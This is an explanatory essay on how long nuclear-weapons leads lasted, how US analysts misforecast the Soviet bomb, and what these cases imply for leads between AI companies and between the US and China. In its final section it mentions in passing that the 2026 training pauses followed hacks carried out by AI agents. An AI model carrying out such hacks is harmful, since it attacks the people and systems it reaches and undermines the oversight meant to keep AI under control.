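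## Evidence on technological leads and shifts of power

Theories of rivalry usually assume that whoever gets a decisive technology first gains power over the others, and that rivals can roughly predict when someone will get it. The history of nuclear weapons can test both assumptions, because historians know when each country got the bomb, what its rivals had expected, and what the United States gained during its four years as the only nuclear power.

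### How long the nuclear leads lasted

Ord gives these dates for the first five nuclear states:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

Some of these dates depend on definitions. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Britain bought its missiles from the United States. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay on mistaken arms races, reports that the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, 15 months before the United States, so the missile dates presumably refer to weapons ready for use.

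America's lead over its closest rival fell from four years with the fission bomb to between one and three years with the fusion bomb. France and China took much longer to build a fission bomb, although the American government had published a general account of isotope separation, reactors and plutonium within days of bombing Nagasaki. Lack of money, materials or political commitment probably held them back more than lack of basic knowledge.

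The Soviet Union also had spies inside the British and American programs, who by one Soviet estimate obtained 10,000 typed pages. Ord repeats the common view that the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, but warns that nobody can know for sure. The two-year estimate is based mainly on the Soviets having learned in March 1943, instead of August 1945, that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. But in 1943 their program had only about 20 scientists, so they may not have been able to use all of that head start. Uranium captured in Germany also helped. The head of the Soviet program thought it brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year.

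Even America's attempts at secrecy gave information away. The first edition of its public account of the atomic bomb project contained a sentence about by-products that can stall a reactor, and officials removed it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that the missing sentence must be important.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the wartime programs within two months to two years. He concludes that an AI company can't count on building powerful AI first and then using its lead to make the system safe, because rivals would be close behind even if its security matched that of Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He acknowledges that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including many communist sympathisers abroad, and that other countries spied much less successfully.

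### When American analysts expected the Soviet bomb

In October 1946, the American Office of Reports and Estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. According to Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, further analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the analysts, now part of the CIA, thought mid-1953 the most probable date. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was "remotely possible".

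On August 24, 1949, the analysts repeated the mid-1953 forecast for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one five days later. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that the analysts gave the same date again after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

| Forecaster | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet government's own target, set in 1946 | Around the start of 1948 | 20 months too early |
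| British intelligence | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| American analysts, earliest date | Mid-1950 | 10 months too late |
| American analysts, most probable date | Mid-1953 | 46 months too late |

The Soviet target comes from Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The Soviet government had full access to its own project and still misjudged a date about two years away by 20 months.

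The Americans' error came mainly from their assumptions about uranium. They believed the Soviet Union had little good ore, and they expected export controls to keep out the equipment needed to process it. But Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the analysts didn't know about. There was evidence of a much larger program. A source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made only three to five tons a year. The calcium was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month.

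At that rate, the uranium the analysts thought the Soviets had would have run out in less than four years. They trusted their ore figures and concluded that the Soviet program couldn't be that big. In June 1947 they had also considered a worst case in which the Soviets progressed as fast as the Americans had. The resulting date was January 1950, only four months after the actual test, but they treated it as an absolute limit rather than a date to plan for.

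Spying explains only part of the mistake. If it saved the Soviets two years, they would otherwise have had a bomb in August 1951, about when the British forecast it and still almost two years before the American analysts' most probable date.

Analysts could make a similar mistake about AI if they judged a country's progress mainly from the chips it can buy. Export controls may slow a rival, but analysts can't tell from the controls how many chips it has obtained in other ways or how well it uses them.

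### What the American monopoly achieved

The American nuclear monopoly was less powerful than it sounds. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter, puts the American stockpile at 13 warheads in 1947 and 50 in 1948, while Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives 32 and 110. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry the weapons, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took command of the bomber force later that year, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target.

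The Soviet Union had a far larger army in Europe. It had about 175 divisions, while the Americans had the equivalent of two in Germany. American officials thought the Soviets could overrun continental Europe in about six months. According to Holloway, an American military committee concluded in May 1949 that even atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the American nuclear monopoly made Soviet leaders more careful. They dropped their request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew their troops from Iran and didn't press their demands for control of the Turkish Straits. But they kept their hold on Eastern Europe. Holloway adds that the bomb also made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he feared that giving way would invite more pressure.

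In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, but the planes couldn't carry atomic weapons. The Soviets left the air routes open and kept helping Western officials manage air traffic during the airlift that defeated the blockade. They eventually reopened the land routes, having failed to stop the creation of a West German state.

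Fear of the bomb could explain why Soviet leaders were so careful over Berlin, but *The Soviet Union versus the United States* acknowledges little direct evidence that they considered it in their decisions. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Berlin Crises*, find no obvious role for atomic weapons and think that neither Truman nor Stalin wanted another world war so soon. Either motive could explain Stalin's caution, so the Berlin crisis is weak evidence that the atomic monopoly gave the United States much power.

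The bomb probably did more to help the United States protect its position than to extract concessions. Holloway thinks it gave American leaders the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe through NATO in April 1949. But they couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which had a huge army, because they had only a few dozen bombs and unreliable means of delivering them.

The mistaken forecast may have made these years safer. A government that expects its monopoly to last until 1953 has less reason to launch a preventive attack than one that expects to lose it next year. Stalin seems to have worried about such an attack. After the Soviet test, he said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or more later, the Soviets might have had an atomic bomb "tested" on them.

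### Races based on mistakes

Countries have also overestimated how quickly their rivals would develop weapons. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early British and American programs, but Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt to build one. Belfield says that German physicists and officials expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and that other weapons needed the same materials and workers.

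In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". In 1961 American intelligence found only four Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones. A few years earlier, American analysts had also expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of long-range bombers. In 1956 it had 30 of the model they feared, and the United States had built up a fleet of over 2,500 bombers.

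Belfield thinks these fears made the United States build atomic bombs perhaps ten years earlier than it otherwise would have, and long-range missiles about five years earlier. Both figures are guesses, and ten years may be too high, since rivalry with the Soviet Union would soon have given the United States another reason to build the bomb.

Readers of Belfield's essay raised two main objections. One was that he judged people with hindsight, since nobody knew in 1939 that Germany would give up on building a bomb, and a German monopoly would have been terrible enough to justify preparing for it. The other was that his main examples were both overestimates, while he mentioned the underestimate of the Soviet bomb only in passing. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible and said he had meant to give a warning, not to show how often such mistakes happen.

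American estimates of Soviet weapons included large errors in both directions. Analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, then expected more bombers and missiles than the Soviets built. They may have overcorrected after the surprise of 1949, but a handful of cases isn't enough to establish that, or to determine whether governments are now more likely to overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI.

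Better information didn't always stop a race once started. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb program and left the American project. No other scientist resigned for that reason, although a reader of Belfield's essay says everyone at Los Alamos had access to the same information. The United States also didn't slow its missile program after the 1961 missile count. Secrecy made it harder for others to argue for stopping. Officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he revealed why he had left, and the government kept the missile count highly classified.

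### Why diffusion can matter more than arriving first

A government can gain military power from a nuclear bomb without changing the rest of its economy. Most technologies affect a country's power more gradually, as firms and workers learn to use them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this diffusion matters more than inventing a technology first or dominating a new industry.

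In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding emphasises how widely American firms adopted machine tools, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy.

There are only a few such cases, and the United States had other advantages, including its size and natural resources. The cases also concern economic growth over decades, so Ding's argument is compatible with a sudden AI breakthrough giving one country a dangerous military advantage. But it suggests that a country could lead in AI models for years and still gain little economic power if its firms adopted them slowly.

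In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from it and have to be careful where mistakes would be dangerous. If this is right, rivals will often have time to catch up with a new model before it has much effect on the economy.

The best reply is that AI research itself needs much less diffusion. A company can use a new model to build the next one without waiting for customers or new laws, so it could increase its lead before the technology spread elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues point out that outsiders might see little of this progress until the company decided to deploy its AI. But they warn that automating more research may only keep progress at its current pace as further improvements become harder to find.

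### How much a four-month lead is worth

Outsiders can't reliably measure the leads between AI companies, partly because companies keep some of their best models unreleased. Ramez Naam's 80% time horizons for real research tasks give one rough comparison: 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. OpenAI's is about 1.8 times as long, or 0.83 doublings, which is a lead of about three months if the time horizon doubles every four months and about six if it doubles every seven. But the two companies' tasks differed, and the OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment, so Google may not be behind.

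The United States and China are even harder to compare from inputs alone. In 2022 Belfield cited research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, which found that the United States and its allies dominated the supply chain for advanced chips. This was a reason to doubt that China was about to overtake them. But a country's position in the supply chain doesn't show how good its models are, and the figures are too old to settle who is ahead in 2026.

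Suppose that AI ability doubles every four months and a follower is always four months behind. The leader's AI is then twice as capable by this measure. If progress becomes *s* times as fast but the follower still reaches each level four months after the leader, the leader's advantage becomes:

2ˢ

At the normal pace, *s* is 1 and the advantage is a factor of two. At 1.9 times the normal pace, the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic, the advantage is a factor of about 3.7. At ten times the normal pace, the leader makes ten doublings in four months, and the advantage is a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the follower could then do tasks that take a person 12 hours, the leader could do tasks that take a person about six working years.

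The follower could also fall further behind. Suppose that only the leader speeds up tenfold, while the follower keeps doubling its AI's ability every four months. After four months the leader is again about 1,000 times ahead, but closing that gap would now take the follower 40 months, even if the leader stopped. After another four months, the leader would be more than 500,000 times ahead.

These numbers assume that progress can continue at ten times the normal pace. A shortage of chips, slow experiments or a lack of new ideas could stop it much earlier. A thousandfold longer time horizon also doesn't mean a thousand times as much power. In 1948 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it still had to worry about whether it had enough and whether its bombers could reach their targets. AI is easier to copy than a bomb, but a country needs enough chips to run the copies and people or machines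 to act on what the AI produces.

Several things could shrink the follower's lag:

- The follower could use AI to speed up its own research. If it also worked ten times as fast, four months of catching up would take about 12 days, and the leader's advantage would return to a factor of two.
- Ideas could leak through spies, publications or staff who change jobs. With a doubling every four months, Ord's range of two months to two years corresponds to an advantage of between 1.4 and 64 times.
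- The follower could steal a finished model. Soviet spies brought home designs, but their country still had to find uranium and build factories. A thief with enough chips could start using a stolen model almost immediately.
- A successful demonstration could persuade the follower to spend more, as Hiroshima did in the Soviet Union.

The leader could also give up some of its lead by pausing. If it stopped for two months while its rival kept going, a four-month lead would shrink to two months, and the leader's advantage would fall from a factor of two to about 1.4. With a ten-month lead, the same pause would reduce its advantage from a factor of about 5.7 to 4. A company that thinks its rivals are far behind can therefore pause more safely than one in a close race.

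### How beliefs about dates have changed policy

The early arrival of the Soviet bomb quickly changed American plans. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would develop the fusion bomb. In April his officials warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, and they recommended a rapid military build-up. The Korean War, which began in June, made the spending politically possible. Until then, Holloway writes, the build-up had seemed unrealistic.

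Politicians can also benefit from forecasts they don't fully believe. Belfield notes that historians still don't know how far John F. Kennedy believed in the missile gap and how far he used it to attack his opponents. The same question arises with some of Demis Hassabis's urgent language about AI. Someone can give a sincere warning and still exaggerate how precisely anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive.

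Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of early arrival can also make regulation seem more urgent, while forecasts of late arrival can discourage investment or make governments complacent. In 2026, expectations of rapid progress contributed to Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown and to Geoffrey Hinton's appeal to Congress to act within about a year.

The training pauses of 2026 followed hacks by AI agents, so they are weaker evidence that forecasts alone can change what companies do. A longer slowdown would depend more on beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive and how large any lead is. The United States and China, for example, would each need a way to check that the other had slowed down too. Counting chips would help, but the mistakes over Soviet uranium are a reason to inspect data centers and test models as well.
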